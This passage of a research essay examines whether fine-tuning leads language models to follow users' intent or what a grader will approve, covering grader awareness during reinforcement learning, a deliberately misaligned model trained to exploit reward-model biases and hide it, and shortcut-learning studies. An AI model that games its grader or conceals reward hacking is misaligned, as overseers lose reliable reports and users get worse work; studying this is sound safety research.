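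Anthropic did not consider these results a cause for concern about the model's alignment, and it made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. It did say that excessive grader awareness should be monitored because it could meaningfully affect how behaviour generalises to deployment. This judgement is reasonable for a few habits of style, but it is less well supported for environments where a grader would reward something worse, because the steering experiment measured only mild behaviours.

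### How common is it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two weeks earlier, reports how often grader awareness appeared across reinforcement learning as a whole. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes, again with 50 tokens from each. About 5% of them showed grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model didn't mention. This awareness appeared even in ordinary code and in text meant for users. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, but this figure includes episodes whose prompts referred to grading, where thinking about a grader is less surprising.

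The 5% is an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model, and small errors could change it a good deal. If one flagged description is enough to flag an episode, a classifier that wrongly flags one description in a thousand will flag about 5% of episodes even if the model never represents a grader. By the same arithmetic, a grader represented at one token in a thousand will go unnoticed in 95% of episodes. Anthropic had some confidence from other experiments that the verbaliser wasn't merely hallucinating, but didn't trust the method to give precise rates. It thought the true rate could be higher than 5%, and called the model's tendency to reason about grading a trend worth watching.

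For a rough comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar method to look for awareness of tests, and it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The Opus 4.8 count would probably have excluded them, because it left out episodes whose prompts raised the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a rate of 20% on their measure doesn't mean that a model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, which is how Anthropic mostly used it for Mythos 5.

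*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, raises the concern that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This concern applies strongly here because the verbaliser starts as a copy of a Claude model and learns its style from another Claude model's summaries, and a third Claude model judges what it writes. If Claude models tend to describe coding tasks as graded exercises, all three could share that tendency. The check with contrasting phrases is useful because it doesn't need a model to interpret the activations.

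Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives further examples from the autoencoder but no new rate for unspoken grader awareness. In one example, an early snapshot of the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept pointing them towards a therapist and other people in their life. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the verbaliser described one passage as a "reward-model scoring example". This was close to the truth, since the conversation was part of an automated audit. The description doesn't show why the model behaved well, because concern for the user and concern for a score would both have led to the same advice.

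### What pretraining and reinforcement contribute

Pretraining text can give a model a concept of a particular kind of grader, as well as a general concept of being judged. An experiment with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

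When the model added chocolate to a recipe, the verbaliser sometimes described this as an example of known reward-model biases, though the autoencoder's own training data didn't include the invented study. The model had therefore linked its habit to what it had read about graders. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual biases but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, much as they failed to find grader awareness in Mythos 5. Autoencoders trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models, so a low reading at one layer doesn't rule out a representation at another.

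This model's creators planted the concept and then trained the model to use it, so the experiment shows what can happen, but not what usually happens. In Mythos 5, awareness of being graded increased during training mainly where a language-model grader could be exploited, and suppressing that awareness lowered the reward. The simplest explanation is that pretraining supplied a general concept of being graded, and reinforcement learning increased its use where using it raised the reward.

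Mythos 5.1 complicates this account. Anthropic found that most of the model's long coding episodes already contained written reasoning about graders when reinforcement learning began, and the rate then stayed roughly constant, so reinforcement learning on this model can't have created the habit. It could have come from human writing, from supervised fine-tuning or from earlier models, since Anthropic's training data include text that other models generated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that fine-tuning plays a role, though it concerns tests rather than graders. It reports that probes could distinguish evaluation from deployment in every open model studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, and that supervised fine-tuning played a critical role in shaping the models' representation of this distinction.

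Running the same measurement on a base model would help separate these sources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their autoencoders from fine-tuned models, but they say the autoencoders also appear to work on the pretrained versions. If a base model continuing a coding transcript already represented a grader as often as Mythos 5 did late in training, reinforcement learning would have added little.

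## When both concepts fit the data, what decides between them?

A model can represent what a user wants, what the user hopes to hear and what a grader will reward, and it could act on any of these. If all three call for the same response in every fine-tuning example, the loss is the same whichever one the model uses. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) calls this an empirical tie, which the training data may be unable to break. The outcome then depends on the learner and on what it has already learned.

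Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it). In the earlier summariser example, a model can check for a headline figure by reading a few words of the summary, but to check faithfulness it must compare the summary with sixty pages. The headline figure may therefore be more available even if it predicts the marks slightly less well, and researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

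### Extractability in early language models

In 2021, two lines of research on language models seemed to contradict each other. Linear probes could read grammatical structure from pretrained models such as BERT with high accuracy, but after fine-tuning the models often behaved as if they lacked this information. When researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence implies another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In 90% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second.

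Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how extractable the feature is after pretraining, and how much evidence fine-tuning provides. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from growing amounts of data and counted the bits needed to encode the labels it had yet to see. This count is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. If $t$ is the target feature, which always determines the label, and $s$ is a spurious one, the relative extractability of the target is

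$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

This ratio is above 1 when the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. The evidence is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. The labels of these conflict examples follow the target.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once conflict examples reached 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, its MDL was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept relying on the number 2 even when conflict examples were common.

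They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of conflict examples that gave nearly perfect performance. This share tended to be smaller when the target was more extractable, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned the task correctly without any conflict examples.

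Lovering and colleagues also compared relative extractability with average test performance. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.83 for the four pretrained models, but only 0.14 for a network that started from fixed word vectors. The pretrained models could learn each target when they trained on it alone, so they had the information they needed even when they failed. An easily extracted feature could prevent fine-tuning from using a harder one.

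Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same rule with rewards instead of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, and another model scored how positive the text was. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The reward was higher for positive text if the rating was above six and for negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. Across several such tasks, models earned more reward on conflict prompts when the target was easier to extract. With the easiest targets, they did well on these prompts without seeing any in training. To do well on three harder tasks, they needed conflict prompts to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

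Reinforcement learning was less reliable in other respects. Training on prompts with only the spurious feature didn't always teach a model what to do when only the target was present. In the hardest task, a high share of conflict prompts sharply reduced the reward on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that didn't learn a good policy on prompts with neither feature. The reward depended on the target in all of these tasks, so the experiments don't cover a grader that rewards the proxy.

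Both studies used small models and simple features, and Lovering and colleagues noted they hadn't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Later work addressed this by directly changing how available features were.

### Changing availability directly

Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut. They could set how often each feature indicated the right label and separately amplify either in the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would sometimes rely on the shortcut, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would.

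When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased towards the amplified feature, and nonlinear networks were more biased than linear ones. In images where one feature set the colour of a circle and the other the colour of a square, an image classifier also relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive.

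They also trained classifiers to distinguish types of birds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. The classifiers were more accurate on photographs where it didn't match if the researchers had removed parts of the background or its colour. They found a similar effect in classifiers pretrained on a large image collection. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between extractability and use, but it comes from images, where availability is easy to change.

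### A model with two concepts

A small linear model shows how availability can decide between intent and approval. Suppose a pretrained model represents intent as $i$ and approval as $a$, each of which is +1 or −1. It stores intent with strength 1 and approval with strength 2, so fine-tuning receives the input $(i, 2a)$ and learns two weights:

$$\text{score} = w_1 i + 2 w_2 a$$

A positive score means that the model gives one answer, and a negative score means that it gives the other.

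Suppose a linear model gives intent weight $w_1$ and approval weight $w_2$, and approval's feature is twice as large as intent's. If the two agree on every training example, any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, moves the weights only along the direction $(1, 2)$, so it reaches the smallest weights that fit, $(0.2, 0.4)$. Intent then supplies 0.2 of the score and approval supplies $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. If the two later conflict, their contributions have opposite signs, so the score has approval's sign and a size of 0.6.

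Approval is twice as strong as intent but contributes four times as much, because a stronger feature gains weight faster and each unit of that weight adds more to the score. If the strengths were reversed, the weights would be $(0.4, 0.2)$ and intent would decide every case where the two concepts conflict, even though the model never trained on such a case. Finding both concepts with a probe therefore isn't enough to predict which one fine-tuning will use, because that also depends on their relative strengths, which pretraining may change. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that pretraining can teach a model useful preferences between features, but that this takes abundant data.

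Now suppose the training data include conflict examples whose labels follow intent. The fully trained model is the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the score multiplied by the correct label. The weights must satisfy

$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$$

The smallest solution is $(1, 0)$, so the model ignores approval. This holds however few conflict examples there are, but only if training continues for long enough. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are conflicts, the first gradient step moves the weights in the direction $(1, 2(1-2p))$. Intent wins a conflict after this step only if

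$$1 > 4(1-2p)$$

which means that conflicts must exceed 37.5% of the data. With fewer conflicts, approval wins at first and further training has to correct it. If each step adds a tenth of the average gradient of half the squared error, the correction takes 15 steps when 10% of the examples are conflicts and 147 steps when 1% are. Fine-tuning often stops early, so a dataset that would eventually select intent may still produce a model that acts on approval.

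### When raters label the conflicts

People usually collect more training data from the same source. If the raters who supplied the first labels also label the conflict examples, the labels follow approval. The constraints become $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$ and $-w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is $(0, 0.5)$.

| Training examples | Final weights | Intent's part of the score | Approval's part | Winner in a new conflict |
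|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicts | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Approval |
| Conflicts with labels that follow intent | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Intent |
| Conflicts with labels that follow the rater | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | Approval |

The extra data remove what little influence intent had. The same would happen to the summariser if the company added more reports like the boiler trial but kept the same raters. The conflict examples in the GPT-2 and BERT experiments helped because their labels or rewards followed the target feature.

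A company might pay experts to label some of the conflicts. Suppose experts label a share $q$ of the conflict examples according to intent, and raters label the rest. In the linear model, after full training under squared error, intent contributes a share $q$ of the score and approval contributes $1-q$. Intent therefore outweighs approval only if experts label more than half of the conflicts, whatever strengths the model started with. This calculation assumes that the model can't tell which cases the experts will judge. If it can, it may learn to follow intent only in those cases.

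The same arithmetic gives some support to the hopeful view of pretraining. Suppose intent has strength 2, approval has strength 1, and 10% of the examples are conflicts with rater-made labels. The model follows intent for the first 14 steps and switches to approval on the 15th. A strong intended concept can therefore survive limited training on flawed labels. This period resembles Wentworth's noise window, and it ends with further training on the same labels.

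### The neural tangent kernel

When a network learns from one example, its answers to others also change. A model that learns to report a misleading headline figure in one summary may become more likely to do so in the next. For each pair of inputs, the neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one would change the output on the other. If $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\nabla f(x)$ records how that output responds to each parameter, the kernel is

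$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

If the kernel stays roughly fixed during training, we can divide what the network learns into separate patterns of answers, called eigenfunctions. The network learns each pattern at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue, $\lambda$. With learning rate $\eta$, the share of a pattern still unlearned after time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$.

The worked example has two patterns. When intent and approval conflict in 10% of the examples, and the labels in those examples follow intent, the patterns' eigenvalues are about 4.69 and 0.31. The fast pattern uses both concepts but relies mainly on approval. The slow pattern is the correction that separates intent from approval, and the network takes about 15 times as long to learn it. With no conflict examples, the slow pattern's eigenvalue is zero, so the network never learns the correction.

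In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that shortcuts in general correspond to patterns with large eigenvalues. They analysed linear networks trained on clustered data, in which most examples belonged to clusters that shared a shortcut. Patterns associated with larger clusters had larger eigenvalues, so the networks learned them faster. So a concept can have an advantage because the model stores it strongly or because many training examples display it.

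This advantage can last after training has finished. Suppose two clusters contain 90% and 10% of the data, their centres lie at right angles to each other and each centre is at distance 1 from the origin. Under a squared-error loss, the formula in Lim and colleagues' paper gives the corresponding features weights of

$$\frac{0.9}{\sigma^2 + 0.9} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.1}{\sigma^2 + 0.1}$$

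where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within the clusters. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the size of the cluster hardly matters. If it is 0.1, they are 0.9 and 0.5. When examples vary more within each cluster, the rarer kind has less influence on the trained network.

Lim and colleagues then measured how closely different labels matched the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained image classifier. For photographs of birds and celebrities, labels corresponding to the classifier's shortcut matched more closely than the correct labels did. They also tested a small network on images of digits with a corner patch that usually indicated the answer. Larger patches made the shortcut more available by this measure. But the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present, and the proofs cover only linear networks.

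Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks are nearly unbiased, using data with many cases where the two features disagreed. Those cases gave the network enough information to set the weights, and a linear network can cancel a difference in strength by giving the stronger feature a smaller weight. The worked example has no such cases, so the data leave the weights undetermined and the difference in strength decides the outcome. Hermann and colleagues' proof also uses a narrow test of bias, which is whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of answers. In their setting, a linear network has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, so rescaling can change only the size of that pattern.

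### Memorised exceptions

The solution $(1, 0)$ depends on the model having no other way to fit the conflict examples. But real examples have distinctive details, such as an unusual phrase or a rare place name, that a model can use to memorise the correct answer.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a problem much like the worked example. One feature always gave the correct label. A shortcut feature was ten times as strong but gave the wrong label in 10% of cases, and 298 other features were random noise. A linear model fitted all 1,000 training examples. When the researchers reversed the shortcut so that it was wrong in 90% of cases, the model's accuracy fell below 40%. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and noise for the exceptions, although the first feature alone could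 have classified every example correctly.

The worked example shows why this can be the smallest solution. Suppose there are $k$ conflict examples with labels that follow intent, and each has a distinctive detail of strength $m$ that appears nowhere else. The other examples have no such details. Fitting the conflict examples partly through these details then costs less weight than relying entirely on intent. Minimising the total squared weight gives approval this part of the score on a new example:

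$$\frac{4}{5 + 16k/m^2}$$

The model follows the intended concept over the proxy only if this is below one half, which requires more than $3m^2/16$ conflict examples. Two are enough if the details have strength $m = 3$, but 19 are needed if $m = 10$. So the number of conflict examples matters as well as their share, and a perfect training score doesn't show that the model learned the intended concept from them.

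Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to a preference for large margins. They show that, in their linear problem, a model required to have the same margin on every example would use only the fully reliable feature. Lim and colleagues found that penalising large margins doesn't always remove the shortcut. Lim and colleagues' data vary within clusters, so no single feature fits the labels as neatly as in Puli and colleagues' problem. Each explanation may be right for different datasets.

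### Where the linear picture may fail

The linear picture fits best when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). A fixed kernel often described fine-tuning well when they presented the task as filling in a missing word, which resembled the models' pretraining. It worked less well without a suitable prompt, and even with one it didn't describe fine-tuning on every task.

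*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) showed that developers can keep training close to the linear case by penalizing movement of the parameters away from their pretrained values. But too strong a penalty can make fine-tuning less effective. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't provide the same guarantee, because it limits changes in the model's outputs, not its parameters.

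Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Malladi and colleagues note that its early steps depend on the sign of each gradient, not its size. In the worked example without conflicts, both weights would then grow equally and reach $(1/3, 1/3)$. Approval would supply two thirds of the score, compared with four fifths under ordinary gradient descent. This change favours intent, but adding conflicts whose labels follow intent would reverse the advantage. The first step would then favour approval until conflicts reached 50% of the examples, compared with 37.5% for ordinary gradient descent. These figures assume that each concept has its own weight, whereas a real network spreads a concept over many parameters.

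Fine-tuning can also change the concepts' strengths. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that real networks are often far from the fixed-kernel case and that their internal representations adapt to the task. If the labels match intent, the network may strengthen intent until a small advantage for approval no longer matters. Labels that match raters' judgments could strengthen approval in the same way. A measurement of the concepts' strengths taken after pretraining would then become less informative as fine-tuning continued.

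*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what such changes do in a simplified network. Training tends to spread weight over several features when the features stay fixed, and to use as few as possible when they can adapt. In the worked example without rater-labelled conflicts, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights is $(0, 0.5)$, so approval would supply the whole score. Pretraining also affects the result, because under some initial settings it makes the features it used easier for fine-tuning to reuse. Anguita and colleagues found related effects in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on arithmetic, but they didn't test large language models.

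Reinforcement learning may also break ties. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the one closest to the model's original behaviour, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move the model much further away. If a faithful summary and a flattering one would both receive full reward, the outcome may therefore depend on which the model already tends to write, and not only on how strongly it represents each concept. But this preference concerns behaviour on the training task. If pursuing intent and pursuing approval produce the same outputs on every training prompt, both policies are equally close to the original model there, so the preference doesn't decide between them.

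The evidence for the basic rule comes from features such as verb agreement, patches of colour and the backgrounds of photographs. Researchers can tell exactly when one of these features is present and can vary it independently of the others. Intent and approval are harder to separate, because a model may infer what a rater will approve partly from what the user wants. If so, fine-tuning that strengthens the representation of approval could also strengthen the representation of intent it depends on, while still teaching the model to follow approval when the two conflict. A useful test would measure how extractable both concepts are in a base model, fine-tune the model on data where they agree, and then check which one it follows when they conflict.

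## Does more pretraining tilt the choice towards the intended concept?

More pretraining could tilt the choice if a concept's strength after pretraining affects whether fine-tuning uses it. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested this on ambiguous or biased data and found that more pretraining usually favoured the intended feature. But the shortcuts in their data were shallow, such as a particular word or the background of a photograph. The finding may not extend to abstract proxies such as "what the rater will approve", because pretraining makes those concepts clearer too.

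### How much text a preference takes

*Learning Which Features Matter* reports the most direct test. The researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned these models, and the public version pretrained on about 30 billion words, to sort sentences into two classes, using data that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. Each test sentence had only one of these two features. Each of the 20 tasks paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature such as length or title case.

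The models needed far more pretraining text to prefer grammatical features than to represent them. When only one rule fitted the data, most models learned it, including most of those with little pretraining, so they could represent the grammatical features. When both rules fitted, the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public version consistently leaned towards grammar, and even it often chose the surface rule.

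The researchers also added a few conflict examples whose labels followed the grammatical rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict examples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there with none |

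The public model usually relied on grammar rather than "the", even though the word matched the labels perfectly. Title case was harder to override. In one task, the model needed 10 conflict examples in 10,000 before it favoured the grammatical rule. The overall trend likely arises because grammar helps to predict words in almost any sentence, whereas title case seldom does. This supports the hopeful view of pretraining, because the models' preference for grammar did not come from fine-tuning.

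### A few hundred counterexamples

That preference may not extend to harder tasks. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) returned to the inference task on which BERT had treated shared words as a sign that one sentence implies another, and tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and a large RoBERTa model, with ten times as much pretraining text, scored 77.1%.

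Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 were counterexamples, in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, but the first did not imply the second. Among the pairs where the first sentence did not imply the second, Tu and colleagues removed those with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models fell to nearly chance level on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models generalise from a few counterexamples, but it had not made them avoid the shortcut without any.

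Some distinctions take more counterexamples to learn than others. A second task required models to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, and the training data contained only 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On a test set of such pairs, the pretrained models scored 36–43%, compared with 41% for the model without pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each kind of difficult pair, the models quickly reached 100% on the HANS pairs but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs, even with almost 12,000 examples. The questions were longer than the HANS sentences and had more complex grammar.

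Pretrained models also needed time to learn from the counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on difficult pairs kept rising until about the tenth. The ordinary test score was therefore not enough to tell whether BERT was still improving on the difficult pairs. The linear model with two concepts was also slow to correct.

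### Why guessing missing words helps

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) offers an explanation for why pretrained models resist single-word shortcuts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, and a director's name appears in 90% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones. A classifier that uses only the name will be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a pretrained model has learned to predict from the rest of a review whether the name appears in it. If the rest of the review is informative about the name only through its sentiment, the model will give a probability of 0.9 for positive reviews and 0.1 for negative ones. This probability identifies the sentiment every time, so it is a better feature than the name itself and just as simple to use.

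More generally, let $X_1$ be the shortcut word, $X_2$ its context and $Y$ the label, and let $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$ be the model's guess. Chiang proves that if the guess is perfect and the context fully determines the label, then

$$I(\Pi; Y) \ge I(X_1; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A second theorem shows that a classifier can learn from $\Pi$ at least as easily as from the word.

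Chiang tested the idea on small artificial networks by first training one layer to predict the shortcut from its context. With the strongest shortcut and the largest context, a two-layer network then reached perfect accuracy in 857 steps instead of 1,953. With the weakest shortcut, the extra training made little difference. The theorems don't guarantee the same benefit in practice, because fine-tuning normally gives the model the whole sentence rather than these predictions. A pretrained model also predicts other words, and some of those predictions may depend on the shortcut.

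### Larger models and shortcuts in prompts

Results from question answering mostly point the same way. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to find answers in a passage and measured their reliance on seven shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided the test questions into two groups and compared the model's accuracy between them. The gap was generally smaller for models pretrained on more text than BERT, and a larger version of RoBERTa reduced it by a further 1.2 points on average. In one exception, RoBERTa seemed more sensitive than BERT to how many names of the right type the passage contained, perhaps because it treated a "who" question as a search for any person's name.

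A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt without fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put four labelled examples in a prompt and added an irrelevant word or sentence to those with one label. They then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label. On one set of film reviews, a word trigger reduced accuracy by 6 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 21 points for a 13-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts.

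Their evidence for this is uneven. The smallest GPT-2 model scored about 50% even without the trigger, so it had little accuracy to lose. On product reviews with a sentence trigger, the 13-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than any of the three smaller models in its family. Still, a model that is better at finding patterns in a prompt will plausibly find the unintended ones too. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which performance worsens as models get better at their pretraining objective. One cause was that models repeated memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt.

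Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which of two features GPT-3 would use when the examples in its prompt fit both. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Both the base model and an instruction-tuned version strongly favoured sentiment. But on sentence pairs, the base model tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version used the intended feature. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, the base model followed the intended feature in 39.5% of examples where the two features conflicted, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 59.1%.

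Pretraining alone had therefore produced a useful preference in one kind of task and an unhelpful one in another. Instruction tuning may explain why the second model did better, though the two models' pretraining data also differed. Si and colleagues found that such preferences were hard to override. The tuned model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when it was instructed to use punctuation or when the prompt included conflict examples that favoured punctuation. Such a strong preference helps developers only if it happens to match what they want.

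### When the network already has the right feature

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier to distinguish land birds from waterbirds, using photographs in which the background always matched the bird. On test photographs that included mismatches, its accuracy was 38.4% for the worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy was 94%, which showed that it could recognise the birds even though it had relied on the background when one was present.

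The last layer of such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last layer, on a small set in which every combination was equally common. In the standard version of the bird task, where the background matches in 95% of training photographs, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The gains were smaller for BERT models, from 65.9% to 74.7% on sentence inference and from 55.6% to 70.1% on toxic comments.

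Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on pairs of stacked pictures, where an easy digit at the top always agreed with a harder picture at the bottom. These networks scored 0% when the two halves disagreed. A new last layer could classify the bottom picture accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck.

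Pretraining should help in such cases, because the network can learn the harder feature before it sees the biased data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network pretrained on a general image collection and gave it a new last layer, without training the rest on the bird photographs. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network first. A network without pretraining did much worse. Pretraining helped partly because general image collections contain many birds. On faces and satellite images, training on the task itself improved the features more.

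Izmailov and colleagues also examined a training method that gives extra weight to the combinations of bird and background a model handles worst. It raised accuracy on the worst combination from 68.8% to 90.6%, but after the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the one trained the ordinary way did just as well. The method had mainly changed how the network weighted its features. The background could also still be read from the features after ordinary training, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning had removed the shortcut.

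Retraining the last layer doesn't always solve the problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that the models remained susceptible to shortcuts. The method also needs a balanced set with correct labels. Such a set is easy to build for birds and backgrounds, but for intent and approval, somebody has to correctly judge examples where the two conflict.

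Sometimes the shortcut comes from pretraining. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned to pay attention to backgrounds and then has to recognise ducks. Suppose pretraining leaves a linear model with a weight $w_1$ on a feature $x_1$ that is zero in every fine-tuning example. The gradient for $w_1$ is then also zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change $w_1$, and the model will use $x_1$ again when it appears. Roh and colleagues found that a fine-tuned language model did worse on new kinds of recommendation data than either the original pretrained model or a model trained from scratch. They think it was using misleading features from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

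### Tests on recent models

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found the same problem in models from late 2025. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search also found behaviour triggered by the wrong features in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. The search looks for prompts that cause failures, so its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter these failures.

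Murray and colleagues traced some of Tülu 3's failures to its training data, which are public. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples ask when a famous person invented something they did not invent, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims of this kind too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The error became less common when the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples or added examples with true inventions.

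They also compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The smallest version picked up the unintended patterns most consistently, but the larger ones also showed them clearly. Preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes weakened a pattern and sometimes strengthened it, but generally did not remove it. The comparison varies model size, not the amount of pretraining text, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining. But it shows that a very capable pretrained model can still learn the wrong rule from examples whose answers are all correct.

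The problem persists in other recent tests. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate sentence structures with subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get around refusals. The evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is tentative because the researchers could not confirm what those models had trained on. The study also did not test reasoning models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that handle both images and text on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

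*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data with weak and strong shortcuts. Stronger shortcuts often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best on every task. None of these studies varies the amount of pretraining while holding the rest of the process fixed, so the most direct evidence on the effect of more pretraining still comes from RoBERTa.

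### From a photograph's background to a rater's approval

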